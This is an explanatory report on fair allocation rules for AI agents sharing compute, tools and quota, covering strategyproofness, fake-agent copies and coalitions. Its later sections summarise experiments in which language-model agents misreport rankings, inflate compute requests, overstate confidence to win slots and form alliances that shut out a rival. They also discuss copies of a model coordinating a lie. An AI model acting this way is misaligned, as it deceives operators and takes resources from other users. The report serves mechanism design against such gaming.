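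An agent can use this trick whenever its rivals need two resources together and it needs only one of them. For example, if the rivals need both a sandbox and model quota, an agent that wants only the sandbox can use up the quota first. DRF avoids this because each agent has one useful bundle. An agent that wants only the sandbox gets no benefit from a share of the quota, and it cannot draw on the quota first and then switch.

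### When a table of shares is not a lottery

With one type of resource, any table of shares can serve as a lottery or a timetable, but this is not always possible when agents need one item of each of several types. *Probabilistic Serial Mechanism for Multi-Type Resource Allocation* (Guo, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) gives an example, retold here with two machines, M1 and M2, and two software licences, L1 and L2.

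| | M1 + L1 | M1 + L2 | M2 + L1 | M2 + L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

These shares use up every machine and every licence. But if agent 1 wins M1 and L1, agent 2 must take M2 and L2, a pair the table gives it no share of, so no lottery over whole items can produce these shares. A timetable can't either, because each of agent 2's pairs includes an item that agent 1 is using at the time. The table works only if both agents can run on half of a machine at once.

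Allocating machines and licences separately can miss trades that would benefit both agents. Suppose both agents prefer M1 to M2 and L1 to L2, but agent 1 cares more about the machine and agent 2 more about the licence. Probabilistic serial, run once for each type, gives both agents half of everything, so with independent draws each has a quarter chance of each pair. Both would gain if agent 1 swapped its chance of M2 + L1 for agent 2's chance of M1 + L2. Separate allocation misses this trade because neither run uses information about which type matters more to each agent.

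Guo and colleagues prove that if agents may rank the combinations in any order, no rule can be ordinally efficient and envy-free while always producing shares that a lottery can deliver. If each agent instead ranks combinations lexicographically by type, for example by machine first and then by licence among combinations with the same machine, their extension of probabilistic serial has all three properties. It is also weakly strategyproof, provided that agents do not lie about which type matters more to them.

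### Claims to several units

An agent may also want two machines, or five seats, and value each separately. Earlier examples showed that such an agent can then gain under probabilistic serial by misreporting its ranking, whatever values underlie its true ranking. According to Kojima (2009), in *Random assignment of multiple indivisible objects*, no rule is ordinally efficient, envy-free and weakly strategyproof if each agent receives more than one object, so the problem is not limited to probabilistic serial.

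In *Random assignment with multi-unit demands*, Aziz (2014) showed that the conflict arises even without envy-freeness, as long as the rule ignores the names of agents and objects. The proof uses two agents that each receive two of four machines. Agent 1 ranks the machines A, B, C, D, and agent 2 ranks them B, C, A, D.

- If agent 1 claims to rank them B, A, C, D, the two reports differ only in that A and C trade places. Efficiency gives A to agent 1 and C to agent 2, and symmetry splits B and D equally. Agent 1 gets all of A, half of B and half of D.
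- If instead agent 2 claims to rank them B, A, C, D, then by the same reasoning it gets all of B, half of C and half of D.

If agent 1 does not prefer its lie, its honest bundle either equals the one from the lie or has a larger running total at some step. It cannot hold more than all of A, so a larger total at any step means it holds more than 1.5 machines among A, B and C, and therefore less than half of D. The same applies to agent 2. They cannot both hold less than half of D, because together they must take all of it. If one agent's honest bundle equals the one from its lie, the other agent is left with a bundle that its own lie would improve. So one of them always has a profitable lie.

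Aziz also analysed a way to restore weak strategyproofness that Che and Kojima had sketched. An agent due c units draws on its c favourite available resources at the same time, at equal speed, instead of one at a time. The earlier lies worked because an agent could postpone a machine that nobody else wanted and still get all of it, and this change prevents that. However, the rule loses a lot of efficiency. Suppose agent 1 ranks four machines A, B, C, D, agent 2 ranks them C, B, D, A, and each is due two. Agent 2 ends up with an eighth of A and agent 1 with three eighths of D. These are their last choices, so both would gain by trading an eighth of A for an eighth of D.

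| Property when agents receive several units | Random priority, whole claim in one turn | Probabilistic serial, one resource at a time | Probabilistic serial, several at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinally efficient | no | yes | no |
| Efficient after the draw | yes | yes | no |
| Envy-free (strong form) | no | yes | yes |
| Strategyproof | yes | no | no |
| Weakly strategyproof | yes | no | yes |

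Evidence from students suggests that random priority is not the safe choice it appears to be in theory for an operator worried about lying. In *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, Budish and Cantillon (2012) studied how Harvard Business School allocated courses. Students took turns choosing one course at a time, a procedure that rewards strategic choices. They found that students did choose strategically and that this caused significant losses, but that students were still better off than they would have been under random priority, where each student fills a whole schedule in one turn.

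The reason is that an agent with an early turn uses its last picks on things it barely wants, even if they are another agent's favourites. Suppose two agents each take two of four tools. Agent 1 values A at 10, B at 2, C at 1 and D at 0. Agent 2 values B at 10, A at 2, C at 1 and D at 0. Under random priority, whoever goes first takes A and B, worth 12, and the other gets C and D, worth 1, so each agent can expect 6.5. If they alternate picks, each gets its favourite and one also gets C, so each can expect 10.5. The students' losses from strategic play were smaller than this kind of loss. Whether the same would hold for AI agents depends on how strategically they choose.

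### Tools that can replace each other

Suppose tools A and B have one free seat each. Agent 1 can use only A. Agents 2 and 3 can use A or B, and either is as good as the other. A form that demands a strict ranking forces agents 2 and 3 to pick an order arbitrarily, and their choice determines how often agent 1 gets a seat:

| First on the lists of agents 2 and 3 | Chance of a seat for agents 1, 2, 3 under probabilistic serial | Chance of a seat for agents 1, 2, 3 under random priority |
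|---|---|---|
| B for both | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 |
| A for agent 2, B for agent 3 | 1/2, 3/4, 3/4 | 1/2, 2/3, 5/6 |
| A for both | 1/3, 5/6, 5/6 | 1/3, 5/6, 5/6 |

If the software lists tools alphabetically, agents 2 and 3 put A first, and agent 1 gets A, the only tool it can use, a third of the time. Under probabilistic serial, agents 2 and 3 also have a reason to put A first. If both start with B, agent 2 can raise its chance of a seat from 2/3 to 3/4 by switching to A, because it takes a share of A until A runs out and then moves to B. Under random priority, agent 2 gains nothing by switching, because it gets a seat whenever one is left on its turn, whichever tool it lists first.

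It would be better to ask these agents which tools they can use. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2004), in *Random Matching Under Dichotomous Preferences*, studied two-sided matching in which each person finds each partner either acceptable or not. The *egalitarian rule* makes everyone's chance of an acceptable match as equal as possible. In the example, it gives each agent a seat with probability 2/3.

Katta and Sethuraman (2004), in *A solution to the random assignment problem over the complete domain*, give a procedure for agents and objects. For any group Y of agents, let Γ(Y) be the set of seats that at least one of them can use. The group cannot fill more than |Γ(Y)| seats, so its members' average chance is at most |Γ(Y)|/|Y|. The procedure has three steps:

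1. Find the group with the smallest ratio,

$$\lambda=\min_{Y}\frac{|\Gamma(Y)|}{|Y|},$$

   and if several groups tie, take the largest.
2. If λ is at least 1, give every agent a seat and stop. Otherwise, divide the group's usable seats so that each member has a chance of exactly λ.
3. Remove the group and its seats, and repeat with the agents and seats that remain.

In the example, agent 1 alone and every pair of agents have a ratio of 1, but all three agents together have only two seats, so λ is 2/3. Now suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 can use only A and agent 4 can use either tool. The first three share one seat, a ratio of 1/3, while all four have a ratio of 1/2. The procedure gives each of the first three a third of A and gives B to agent 4. If agent 4 had listed A first, random priority and probabilistic serial would both have given the others only a quarter of A each and left B idle a quarter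 of the time.

The number of groups doubles with every extra agent, so checking them all is impractical for large fleets. Katta and Sethuraman instead treat the problem as water flowing from a source through the agents to the seats. Each agent has an inflow pipe with the same capacity, and each seat drains at most one unit. The algorithm widens the inflow pipes together until some group's seats can drain no more. Standard algorithms quickly find this width, λ.

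The resulting allocation makes the smallest chance as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. No agent envies another, and no agent can gain by lying, even together with others. Members of the tightest group, the one with the fewest usable seats per agent, fill all the seats they can use, so one member can gain only if another loses. No liar would agree to lose, so the losers must be honest. Katta and Sethuraman show that these honest losers would then have had even fewer usable seats per agent than the tightest group, which is a contradiction. The same argument then applies to the next group.

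In the example, if agent 2 denies that it can use B, it competes with agent 1 for one seat, and its chance of getting a seat falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If it denies that it can use A, its chance stays at 2/3.

Ortega (2017), in *Multi-unit Assignment under Dichotomous Preferences*, extends the rule to agents that can use several acceptable objects. Groups of agents still cannot gain by lying about their preferences. The allocation is also *Lorenz dominant*, meaning that for every k, the k worst-off agents together get at least as much as under any other allocation it is compared with. Ortega argues that these properties make the rule more appealing in this setting than giving agents equal budgets of artificial money.

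All this depends on the agents being indifferent between the resources they can use. Suppose agent 2 values A at 1 and B at v, and agents 2 and 3 share their seats equally. If agent 2 reports honestly, it gets a sixth of A and half of B, worth 1/6 + v/2. If it denies that it can use B, it gets half of A, worth 1/2, so it gains by lying whenever v is below 2/3. An operator could ask agents a yes-or-no question about two search tools that return the same results, but not about two models of very different quality.

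### Rankings with ties

Many agents will have both strict preferences and ties, such as finding two chips equally good and a third worse. Katta and Sethuraman extend probabilistic serial to such rankings by running the flow calculation in phases. In each phase, agents point to all the resources tied for best among those left. An agent that points to more than one keeps a claim to an amount without yet fixing which resource it comes from.

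Suppose agent 3 in the running example finds A and B equally good and C worse. Agent 1 still ranks the machines A, B, C, and agent 2 ranks them A, C, B. A is the only top choice for agents 1 and 2, so they use it up by time 1/2. By then agent 3 has a claim to half a machine, which the procedure takes from B. The rest proceeds as it did when agent 3 ranked B first, and agent 3 gets three quarters of B and a quarter of C.

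The extended rule is ordinally efficient and envy-free, but no longer weakly strategyproof. As in the earlier example with ties, agent 3 can raise its total share of A and B from 3/4 to 5/6 by falsely reporting the ranking A, B, C.

Aziz, Luo and Rizkallah (2017), in *Incompatibility of efficiency and strategyproofness in the random assignment setting with indifferences*, proved that no cleverer extension can avoid this. With three or more agents, any rule that agrees with probabilistic serial on strict rankings fails either weak strategyproofness or efficiency after the draw. Their result assumes no fairness condition at all. The argument works in the running example:

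- As before, an efficient rule gives the indifferent agent 3 none of A.
- Agent 3 must therefore get at least 5/6 of B, because otherwise it would gain by claiming to rank the machines A, B, C.
- But then an agent 3 that truly ranks them B, A, C, and gets 3/4 of B for saying so, would gain by pretending to be indifferent.

Aziz and colleagues left open whether some rule unrelated to probabilistic serial could be ordinally efficient, be weakly strategyproof and treat agents the same regardless of their names when rankings contain ties. An operator that wants honest rankings despite ties can use random priority, but should take care over how ties are broken. If agent 2 takes A when it likes B equally well, agent 1 may be left without a seat, and the outcome is inefficient if B then stays free. The operator can prevent this by letting each agent in turn claim one of the seats it likes best without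 specifying which, and assigning particular seats only after everyone has claimed.

### Permissions and caps on groups of tools

Permissions need to be divided only when they are scarce, and the egalitarian rule includes a test for scarcity. All agents can have a tool at once if and only if every group of agents has at least as many seats that one or more of its members can use as it has members. Comparing the total number of seats with the number of agents is not enough. For example, if tool A has one seat and tool B has five, there are enough seats for five agents, but two agents who can use only A still have to share it.

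Tool access can also depend on a scarce resource. Any number of agents may have permission to call a search API, but if its provider allows only 100 calls a minute, the operator has to divide those calls using the rules for a single quota.

Operators may also cap the combined use of several tools. For example, a company might allow only one agent at a time to change its live systems, whichever tool the agent uses. Suppose A and B are two such tools with one seat each, and C is a test environment with two seats. A cap of one covers A and B together. Budish and colleagues' version of probabilistic serial, described earlier for nested quotas, can enforce this cap directly. With the original rankings of the running example, agents 1 and 2 draw on A and agent 3 draws on B. At time 1/3 they have drawn one unit in total, which reaches the cap, so both tools close although neither is used up. All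 three agents then move to C. Agents 1 and 2 each get a third of A, agent 3 gets a third of B, and everyone gets two thirds of C.

The earlier proof of envy-freeness still applies, because when a tool closes, it closes for every agent at once. If a cap covers only some agents, such as one team, a tool can close for them while others continue to draw on it, and the capped agents may envy the others.

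The operator can turn these shares into a lottery because the caps are nested, meaning that the sets of tools covered by any two caps either don't overlap or one contains the other. Budish and colleagues showed that the general condition for such a lottery is that all the limits, including those on what each agent may hold, can be sorted into two nested families.

When caps overlap, shares that satisfy every cap may still be impossible to deliver by lottery. Suppose tools A, B and C have one seat each, and the operator allows only one agent at a time across A and B, one across B and C, and one across A and C. Assigning half of each seat satisfies every cap, since each pair adds up to one, and hands out one and a half seats in total. But only one seat can be filled in any actual outcome, so no lottery can deliver those shares. An operator with overlapping caps like these would have to replace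 them with one cap on all three tools, or give up on handing out exact shares.

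## Copies of an agent and agents that act together

Random priority and probabilistic serial both give every agent an equal claim, so a principal can increase its share by adding agents, which costs almost nothing. Suppose two principals share 100 units of quota and each could use all of it. With one agent each, probabilistic serial gives them 50 units each, and random priority gives each a 50% chance of going first and taking everything. If the second principal presents three agents, probabilistic serial gives it 75 units, and random priority gives it a 75% chance of going first. In general, k agents competing with m others get k/(k + m) of the quota on average, so nine agents against one would get 90%. The first principal can respond by adding agents of its own. If each presents three, each again gets 50 units on average, but six agents are running when two would be enough.

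Computer scientists call this *false-name manipulation*. A rule is *false-name-proof* if a claimant can never do better by adding identities than by making an honest claim under one identity.

### Rules that resist fake agents

*Fairness and False-Name Manipulations in Randomized Cake Cutting* (Tsuruta, Oka and colleagues, 2015) shows that even with one divisible resource, no rule can be efficient, envy-free after the draw and false-name-proof. If two agents both want all of the resource, a rule that wastes nothing and leaves no envy must give each of them half. With three such agents, it must give each a third. One of the original two can therefore add a copy of itself and raise its total from a half to two thirds.

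To remove the temptation to make copies, each agent's share must at least halve whenever another agent joins, so that an agent and its copy together get no more than the agent would have got alone. Tsuruta and colleagues propose a rule that gives each agent 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of a resource when n agents want it. Two agents get half each, but four get an eighth each and leave half of the resource idle, and ten agents together use only about 2%. Tsuruta and colleagues prove that no false-name-proof rule that prevents envy can do better in the worst case.

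An operator that cares less about envy could serve agents in the order they logged in. A principal's first agent then takes all it wants, and later copies add nothing. Copies help again if the operator limits how much each agent may take, because each copy gets its own allowance.

Equal sharing is safe if each principal may collect through only one of its agents. In the first example, the second principal's three agents would be entitled to 25 units each, so it could collect only 25 instead of 50. The principal must name the collecting agent before any draw. Otherwise, if the resource is a single seat, the principal could wait to see which of its three agents wins and would still have three chances in four of getting the seat.

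In *False-name-proof Matching*, Todo and Conitzer (2013) study rules for allocating whole objects when each agent can use only one. Each object has a priority ranking of the agents, based on some characteristic such as a test score. One of these rules is deferred acceptance, the procedure of applications and rejections that Basteck and Ehlers studied with lotteries. Here the characteristics determine which applicant each object keeps. Another is *top trading cycles*, in which each agent points to its favourite object and each object points to the agent with the highest priority for it. The agents in any loop then take the objects they point to.

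In one example, an agent exploits top trading cycles by adding a fake agent. Suppose tools A and B have one seat each, and agents 1 and 2 both prefer A. Agent 1 ranks above agent 2 for A, and agent 2 has the highest priority for B. Agent 1 gets A and agent 2 gets B. Now agent 2 adds a fake agent that has the highest priority for A but asks only for B. Tool A points to the fake agent, which points to B, which points to agent 2, which points to A. This cycle gives agent 2 the seat on A and the fake agent the seat on B, so agent 1 gets nothing. Under deferred acceptance, the fake agent does not change what agents 1 and 2 get, because agent 1 still ranks above agent 2 for A and agent 2 still ranks above the fake agent for B.

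Todo and Conitzer prove that deferred acceptance resists all fakes of this kind, even if they can claim any priority, as long as only the real agent can collect. Top trading cycles resists them in general only if fakes are limited to priorities the real agent could have claimed for itself. However, deferred acceptance can be inefficient, leaving two agents with tools they would rather swap. Both rules also need strict priorities, so they cannot treat equals equally. If the operator breaks ties by lottery, each copy gives the agent another entry.

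The priorities also have to be partly verifiable, because the proofs assume that an agent can understate its characteristic but not overstate it. An operator that puts outage repairs first would therefore need evidence of the outage that the agent cannot produce itself.

### Attaching claims to principals

A simpler remedy keeps both rules but treats each principal as the claimant instead of each agent. Under probabilistic serial, the drawing speeds of a principal's agents then add up to a fixed total. In the first example, the second principal's three agents would each draw at a third of the speed of the first principal's agent, and each principal would get 50 units however many agents it started. A sub-agent takes part of its parent's speed.

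Under random priority, each principal gets one place in the draw and one allowance, which it can divide among its agents. If each agent instead enters the draw with a fraction of its principal's ticket, a principal can still gain by entering more agents. Suppose two principals compete for two seats, and the second splits its ticket evenly among three agents. It has an even chance of taking the first seat. If it does, its two remaining agents hold two thirds of a ticket between them against the first principal's full ticket, so it has a two in five chance of taking the second seat too. On average it gets 1.2 seats instead of one.

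Principals need not have equal weights. An operator could base them on contracts or on the importance of the work, as long as they do not depend on the number of agents. Several guarantees of probabilistic serial survive unequal weights:

- The allocation is still ordinally efficient, because that holds at any drawing speeds.
- Schulman and Vazirani show that it is envy-free per unit of claim, so a principal with half the claim gets at least half as much of its own top k resources as the larger principal does.
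- The earlier condition for honesty under lexicographic preferences still applies to a principal that submits one ranking, but combining its agents' claims makes the condition harder to meet.

Random priority stays strategyproof, since the order and the allowances do not depend on the reports.

Unequal weights cause more problems when the operator turns shares into whole objects. With equal claims, a lottery can be envy-free before the draw and ensure that any envy afterwards would disappear if one object were removed from the envied agent's bundle. Unequal claims can make this impossible. Suppose three identical seats go to three principals, one of which has four times the claim of each of the others, so that the fair shares are two seats, half a seat and half a seat. Whenever the large principal has two seats, at least one small principal has none, and it would still envy the large one,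 relative to their claims, if one of those two seats were removed. Hoefer, Schmalhofer and Varricchio (2022), in *Best of Both Worlds*, give a lottery with a weaker guarantee, under which moving one object from the envied bundle to the envious agent's would end the envy. They prove that no lottery that is fair before the draw can guarantee more.

The remedy works only if the operator can link every agent to one principal and stop a principal from registering twice. Inside a company this is fairly easy, because the company issues the agents' credentials. For outside customers, an email address is not enough, and the operator needs something hard to duplicate, such as a verified business or a payment method.

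Even perfect identity checks do not stop principals from helping each other. Tsuruta et al. give the example of a research group with a deadline that asks colleagues without one to apply for computer time on its behalf. These colleagues are real claimants, so the operator has no false identity to detect.

### Why a fair draw cannot be proof against groups

A rule is *group-strategyproof* if no group can misreport together so that some members gain and none lose. In *Fairness and group-strategyproofness clash in assignment problems*, Bade (2016) proves that with at least three agents and three objects, no group-strategyproof rule can both produce only efficient outcomes and treat equals equally.

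Her proof leads back to the rankings of the running example. Suppose all three agents really rank the machines A, B, C, but agent 2 reports A, C, B and agent 3 reports B, A, C. With honest reports, equal treatment gives everyone a third of each machine. The proof finds the effect of each lie separately and then combines them:

1. If only agent 3 lies, an efficient rule gives it none of A, so agents 1 and 2 get half of A each.
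2. If only agent 2 lies, strategyproofness keeps its share of A at a third, and efficiency gives it none of B. Agents 1 and 3 each get a third of A and half of B.
3. If both lie, agent 2's share of A must be the same as in step 1, because its first choice is A under either report. It gets half of A. Agent 3's total share of A and B must be the same as in step 2, which is 5/6.

The two lies together raise agent 2's share of its favourite machine from 1/3 to 1/2 and agent 3's combined share of its top two machines from 2/3 to 5/6. Suppose agent 2 values A at 1, B at 0.2 and C at 0, while agent 3 values them at 1, 0.9 and 0. Under random priority, agent 2's value rises from 0.40 to 0.50 and agent 3's from 0.63 to 0.75. Each lie helps the other agent, because agent 2 stops competing for B and agent 3 stops competing for A, but either agent would lose by lying alone. Agent 1 gains too, since it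 also gets half of A.

In that example, both liars gain only because of their particular values. Zhang (2017) gives a case in which two agents gain under any values that fit their ranking, while a third agent loses. In this case, agents 1 and 2 both rank the machines A, B, C, and agent 3 ranks them B, C, A. The table shows the minutes each agent gets under random priority.

| Reports | Agent 1's minutes on A, B, C | Agent 2's minutes on A, B, C | Agent 3's minutes on A, B, C |
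|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 30, 10, 20 | 30, 10, 20 | 0, 40, 20 |
| Agents 1 and 2 both report B, A, C | 30, 20, 10 | 30, 20, 10 | 0, 20, 40 |
| Only agent 1 reports B, A, C | 10, 30, 20 | 50, 0, 10 | 0, 30, 30 |

Agent 3 wants A least, so the pair can compete for B first and still get all of A between them. Each gets ten more minutes on B and ten fewer on C. Probabilistic serial gives the same shares in the first two rows. Zhang (2019), in *Efficient and fair assignment mechanisms are strongly group manipulable*, proves that every rule with efficient outcomes, equal treatment of equals and two further fairness conditions can be manipulated by lies like this one. The exception is when only two objects are scarce and every agent would accept either, where Zhang's earlier work shows that no group can gain under probabilistic serial or random priority.

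Bade notes that choosing in a fixed order is group-strategyproof. Random priority loses this protection because the order is drawn at random. If agent 1 knows that it goes first, it gains nothing by taking B and leaving A for agent 2. Before the draw, each of the two is equally likely to benefit, so both can expect to gain from the arrangement.

### When a group's claim is small enough

Probabilistic serial does resist groups that are small compared with the supply. Schulman and Vazirani prove that a group S of agents with lexicographic preferences cannot gain by lying together if

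$$\min_j q_j \;\ge\; \sum_{i\in S} r_i,$$

where $q_j$ is the supply of resource j and $r_i$ is agent i's claim. Every resource must be at least as large as the group's combined claim.

The proof extends the one for a single liar. Unless every member already gets only its first choice, some agent outside the group holds part of every resource and takes part of what the members leave. At least one member therefore ends up worse off and would not have agreed to the plan.

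A group can fail this test even if each member passes it alone. Suppose there are three types of machine, A, B and C, with two copies and 120 minutes in total of each. Four agents each claim 90 minutes. Agents 1 and 2 rank the types A, B, C, and agents 3 and 4 rank them B, C, A. No single claim exceeds 120 minutes, so no agent can gain by lying alone, but agents 1 and 2 together claim 180 minutes. If they report honestly, each gets 60 minutes on A and 30 on C. If both move B ahead of A, each gets 60 minutes on A and 30 on B, which is better under any values that fit their ranking.

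In the earlier example, where each token pool holds 20 claims, a group of up to 20 agents passes the test, but a principal with 30 agents does not.

### Why copies are a likelier coalition than strangers

Under the theorem, a group gains only if no member loses. Unrelated agents would probably insist on this condition, but agents of one principal may not. In the last row of the table of minutes, agent 1 lies alone and loses 20 minutes on A to agent 2. Together, the pair has ten more minutes on B and ten fewer on C than if both were honest. If agent 2 also lies, the pair gains another ten minutes on B. A principal that runs both agents and values their time equally therefore gains from each lie, even though the agent that tells it may lose.

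Two unrelated agents would find this plan hard to keep. If agent 1 expects agent 2 to report B first, agent 1 does best by reporting honestly, which gives it 50 minutes on A instead of 30. The temptation to break the plan is stronger under random priority, because the agent drawn first has to pass over A while A is still free. Agents that work for the same principal have no reason to break the plan.

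Copies of one model may not need to communicate to coordinate a lie. Agents 1 and 2 have the same ranking and tell the same lie, so two copies with the same information could each arrive at it independently. An agent that considers only the effects of its own report would be honest under random priority. But if it expects its copy to reason exactly as it does, it may compare only the first two rows of the table and choose the second. This is harder in Bade's example, because the two agents must tell different lies and agree on who tells which. Agents that can exchange messages could agree on this, and language-model agents have formed alliances over GPUs in experiments described below.

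Treating the principal as the claimant removes much of the problem among agents of the same principal. Suppose that, under random priority, agents 1 and 2 share one place in the draw and a two-hour allowance. They take machines A and B if they go first and A and C if they go second, and they can't do better by misreporting their preferences. Under probabilistic serial, a principal that claims two hours when each machine supplies only one could still gain by listing B first, so the operator would also have to limit each principal's claim to the smallest supply of any machine.

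Neither measure applies to copies of one model that work for different principals, because each copy has its own legitimate claim. The copies may still misreport their preferences in the same way. Having agents choose in turn helps, because to act on a false report, a copy would have to give up a better machine after seeing its place in the order.

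## What language-model agents report when they compete for resources

Theory gives the most that an agent could gain by lying, but few experiments have tested whether a language model would lie. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, knew of no earlier systematic study of language models in markets of this kind. They had five agents each submit a ranking of five places, and one of five rules then assigned the places. Each prompt contained the agent's true ranking, so the researchers could check every report against it. It also contained the other agents' rankings, which makes lying as easy as possible.

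The agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each rule was tested with both models, three cover stories (jobs, high schools and nursery schools) and five sets of rankings. There were 100 trials of each combination, which gave 3,000 trials and 15,000 reports per rule. The jobs and schools also ranked the agents, but random priority does not use those rankings.

| Rule | How it assigns places | Can a lie help? | Truthful reports |
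|---|---|---|---|
| Random priority | Agents come up in random order, and each gets the best remaining place on its list | No | 99–100% |
| Deferred acceptance | Agents apply down their lists, and each place keeps the best applicant so far | No | About 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | The same, rerun without applications that shut others out and came to nothing | Sometimes | About 87% |
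| Top trading cycles | Agents and places point to their favourites, and agents in a loop take the places they point to | No | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini, higher for GPT |
| Boston | The same applications, but every acceptance is final at once | Often | Far fewer than under the others |

The two figures for deferred acceptance are averages over the two sets of rankings in which some lies help an agent under the adjusted form. The appendix prints the same instructions for both forms, probably by mistake, so the gap between 95% and 87% should be treated with some caution.

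Random priority came closest to theory. Its outcomes were efficient in at least 99% of trials in every setting, even though the agents submitted ranked lists, which people find harder than choosing in turn. In the two human experiments that Hoshino and colleagues cite for comparison, 40% to 60% of people reported truthfully under random priority, though the instructions differed. A central rule also did much better than negotiation. When agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds with randomly assigned partners, at most 46% of outcomes in any setting were efficient. Agents that chose their own partners did better, with GPT reaching 84% to 93% for one set of rankings, but most settings stayed below 70%.

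Top trading cycles is also strategyproof, yet Gemini often misreported under it. Even a modest misreporting rate per agent makes it much less likely that a whole group is truthful. If each of five agents independently tells the truth 80% of the time, all five do so in only a third of trials, compared with 95% if each is truthful 99% of the time. In some of the job-market settings, fewer than half of the outcomes under top trading cycles were efficient. The procedure takes longer to explain than random priority, and the agents may have misunderstood it or misreported in a failed attempt to do better.

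Under the Boston rule, lies were common, and the liars usually got a place at least as good as they would have by being truthful. Under the adjusted form of deferred acceptance, lying often backfired. People given the same two sets of rankings had behaved differently from the models. About 55% of them were truthful under ordinary deferred acceptance, where lying never helps, and about 70% under the adjusted form, where it sometimes does. The models were more truthful under ordinary deferred acceptance.

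The cover story affected the results, although all three versions described the same problem. Agents in the job market reported truthfully about 4 percentage points less often on average than agents applying to schools or nurseries, and their outcomes were efficient about 7 points less often. Most of this drop came from GPT under deferred acceptance, adjusted deferred acceptance and top trading cycles. Truth-telling under random priority hardly changed.

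GPT-5.2 ran at its default setting, which has no separate reasoning stage before the answer, but some agents still named the rule and its dominant strategy in their written explanations, though the prompt mentioned neither. Part of their honesty may therefore come from recalling textbooks on market design, and a model might not recognise random priority once an operator has added allowances or joint limits. Hoshino and colleagues suggest publishing explanations of a rule's properties so that models can draw on them. For probabilistic serial this could work against the operator, since the same literature explains how to game it.

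### Probabilistic serial is still untested on AI agents

Probabilistic serial was not among the five rules, and none of the compute experiments described below used it. For now, predictions about how AI agents would report under it have to rely on evidence from people and from similar rules.

In *An experimental study on the incentives of the probabilistic serial mechanism* (2014), Hugh-Jones, Kurino and Vanberg put people in some situations where theory predicted a gain from misreporting their preferences and in others where it predicted none. Participants misreported little when it would have helped them and a significant amount when it brought no benefit. Misreports that don't help the person making them still damage the allocation, because probabilistic serial is efficient and envy-free only with respect to the reported rankings.

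Language models did something similar under the adjusted form of deferred acceptance, where a profitable lie exists but is hard to work out. Under the Boston rule, where the lie is easy to see (skip a popular first choice that the agent would probably miss), they lied often and well. The basic lie under probabilistic serial is probably between these two in difficulty. In the running example, agent 3 has to notice that no other agent will take any of B until A runs out. A model that sees all the rankings could work this out, but it may not if it answers immediately.

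A small experiment could test this directly. Let agent 3 value B at 1, A at v and C at 0, and show it the other agents' rankings, A, B, C and A, C, B. Ranking A first raises agent 3's expected value only under probabilistic serial, and only if v is above 0.75. The experimenter could run both rules with v at 0.6 and at 0.9 and count how often the model ranks A first. A model that does so only under probabilistic serial with v at 0.9 is manipulating the rule. If it does so at similar rates in all four cases, it is confused, and a better explanation might fix that.

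### Rules that reward a bigger claim

The experiments on compute used rules that are easier to exploit. In Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, five agents that produced images, text, video, code and voice shared a server with 20 units of compute per round, for five rounds. Each could ask for 2 to 8 units. If the requests added up to more than 20, the server multiplied every request by

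$$\left(\frac{20}{\text{total requested}}\right)^2.$$

The table works out what this does to the agents, next to what max-min fairness would give them.

| Requests | Units received in the experiment | Units received under max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| All five ask for 4 | 4 each | 4 each |
| One asks for 8, the others for 4 | 5.6 for the one, 2.8 for each of the others | 4 each |
| All five ask for 8 | 2 each | 4 each |

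In any single round, an agent does best by asking for 8, whatever the others request. The others' requests always total at least 8, so the agent's allocation keeps rising with its own request up to the limit. If every agent reasons this way, each gets half of what it would have had if all had shown restraint.

Huang and colleagues varied only the goals in the prompt. One version put the agent's own task first and avoiding overload second, one reversed the order, and one stated both goals without ranking them. The last two versions led to less throttling than the first, but throttling occurred under all three, even though the agents saw the size of the cut after every round. Some agents kept asking for more and left it to the others to cut back. Under max-min fairness, an instruction to put the system first would have been unnecessary, because no agent in this example can get more than 4 units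 by asking for more.

Agents have even more reason to exaggerate when a small exaggeration can win them a whole slot. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied groups of six agents running on Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro models. Each agent stated how confident it was that its own contribution was relevant, and the two most confident advanced to the next stage. The researchers fixed each agent's contribution and initial confidence, then asked for its confidence again under different payoffs. When agents were rewarded only for being selected, stated confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a neutral second request, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff for a slot.

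Rewarding accuracy as well reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. The arithmetic explains why. Under the scoring rule that Zhou and colleagues used, overstating confidence by d costs an agent ηd² on average, where η is the weight on accuracy. If crossing the cutoff is worth b, the lie pays whenever

$$b > \eta d^2.$$

When η is 1, an agent 0.05 below the cutoff loses only 0.0025 by exaggerating, so almost any benefit from the slot outweighs the penalty. In a separate run, the agents had a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report, and 75.3% crossed the cutoff under the same kind of accuracy reward. Two rules that also used payments to cancel the value of the slot reduced this to 2.1% and 0.8%.

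Random priority needs no such payments, since no report can move an agent up the order. Under probabilistic serial, a false ranking can benefit an agent, but the average gain in simulations was a few percent, a much weaker incentive than gaining a whole slot. The agents' readiness to exaggerate here is therefore poor evidence of how they would behave under either rule, though it does show that language models respond to an incentive to misreport when it is plain.

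### Alliances, misleading messages and restraint

In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents competing for a GPU formed alliances. Agents A, B and C each had a job with a 6-hour first stage and a 4-hour second stage. The GPU cost $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour after that. Each agent started with $180, exactly enough for a first stage at the lower price, and earned $500 for finishing that stage. An agent that finished a stage went to the back of the queue and could then move one other agent to the front.

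In four of six trials, A used this power to put C ahead of B, and it never helped B. C moved A forward in four trials, often describing this as returning a favour, and moved B forward in two. When these moves were free, A and C tended to use up all 20 cheap hours, and B could not complete its job. With a fee of $80 per move, A and C helped each other only until A had completed its job.

"Conspiracy" is a little too strong a word for this. B was already next in line when A finished its first stage, so A could only help C or do nothing. In some trials, A said it helped C just to unsettle its rivals. The ordinary queue would also have worked badly for the agents. If all three had run their first stages in turn, they would have used 18 of the lower-priced hours, leaving too few for anyone to run a second stage. At the higher price, a second stage costs $600, and each agent would have had only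 $500.

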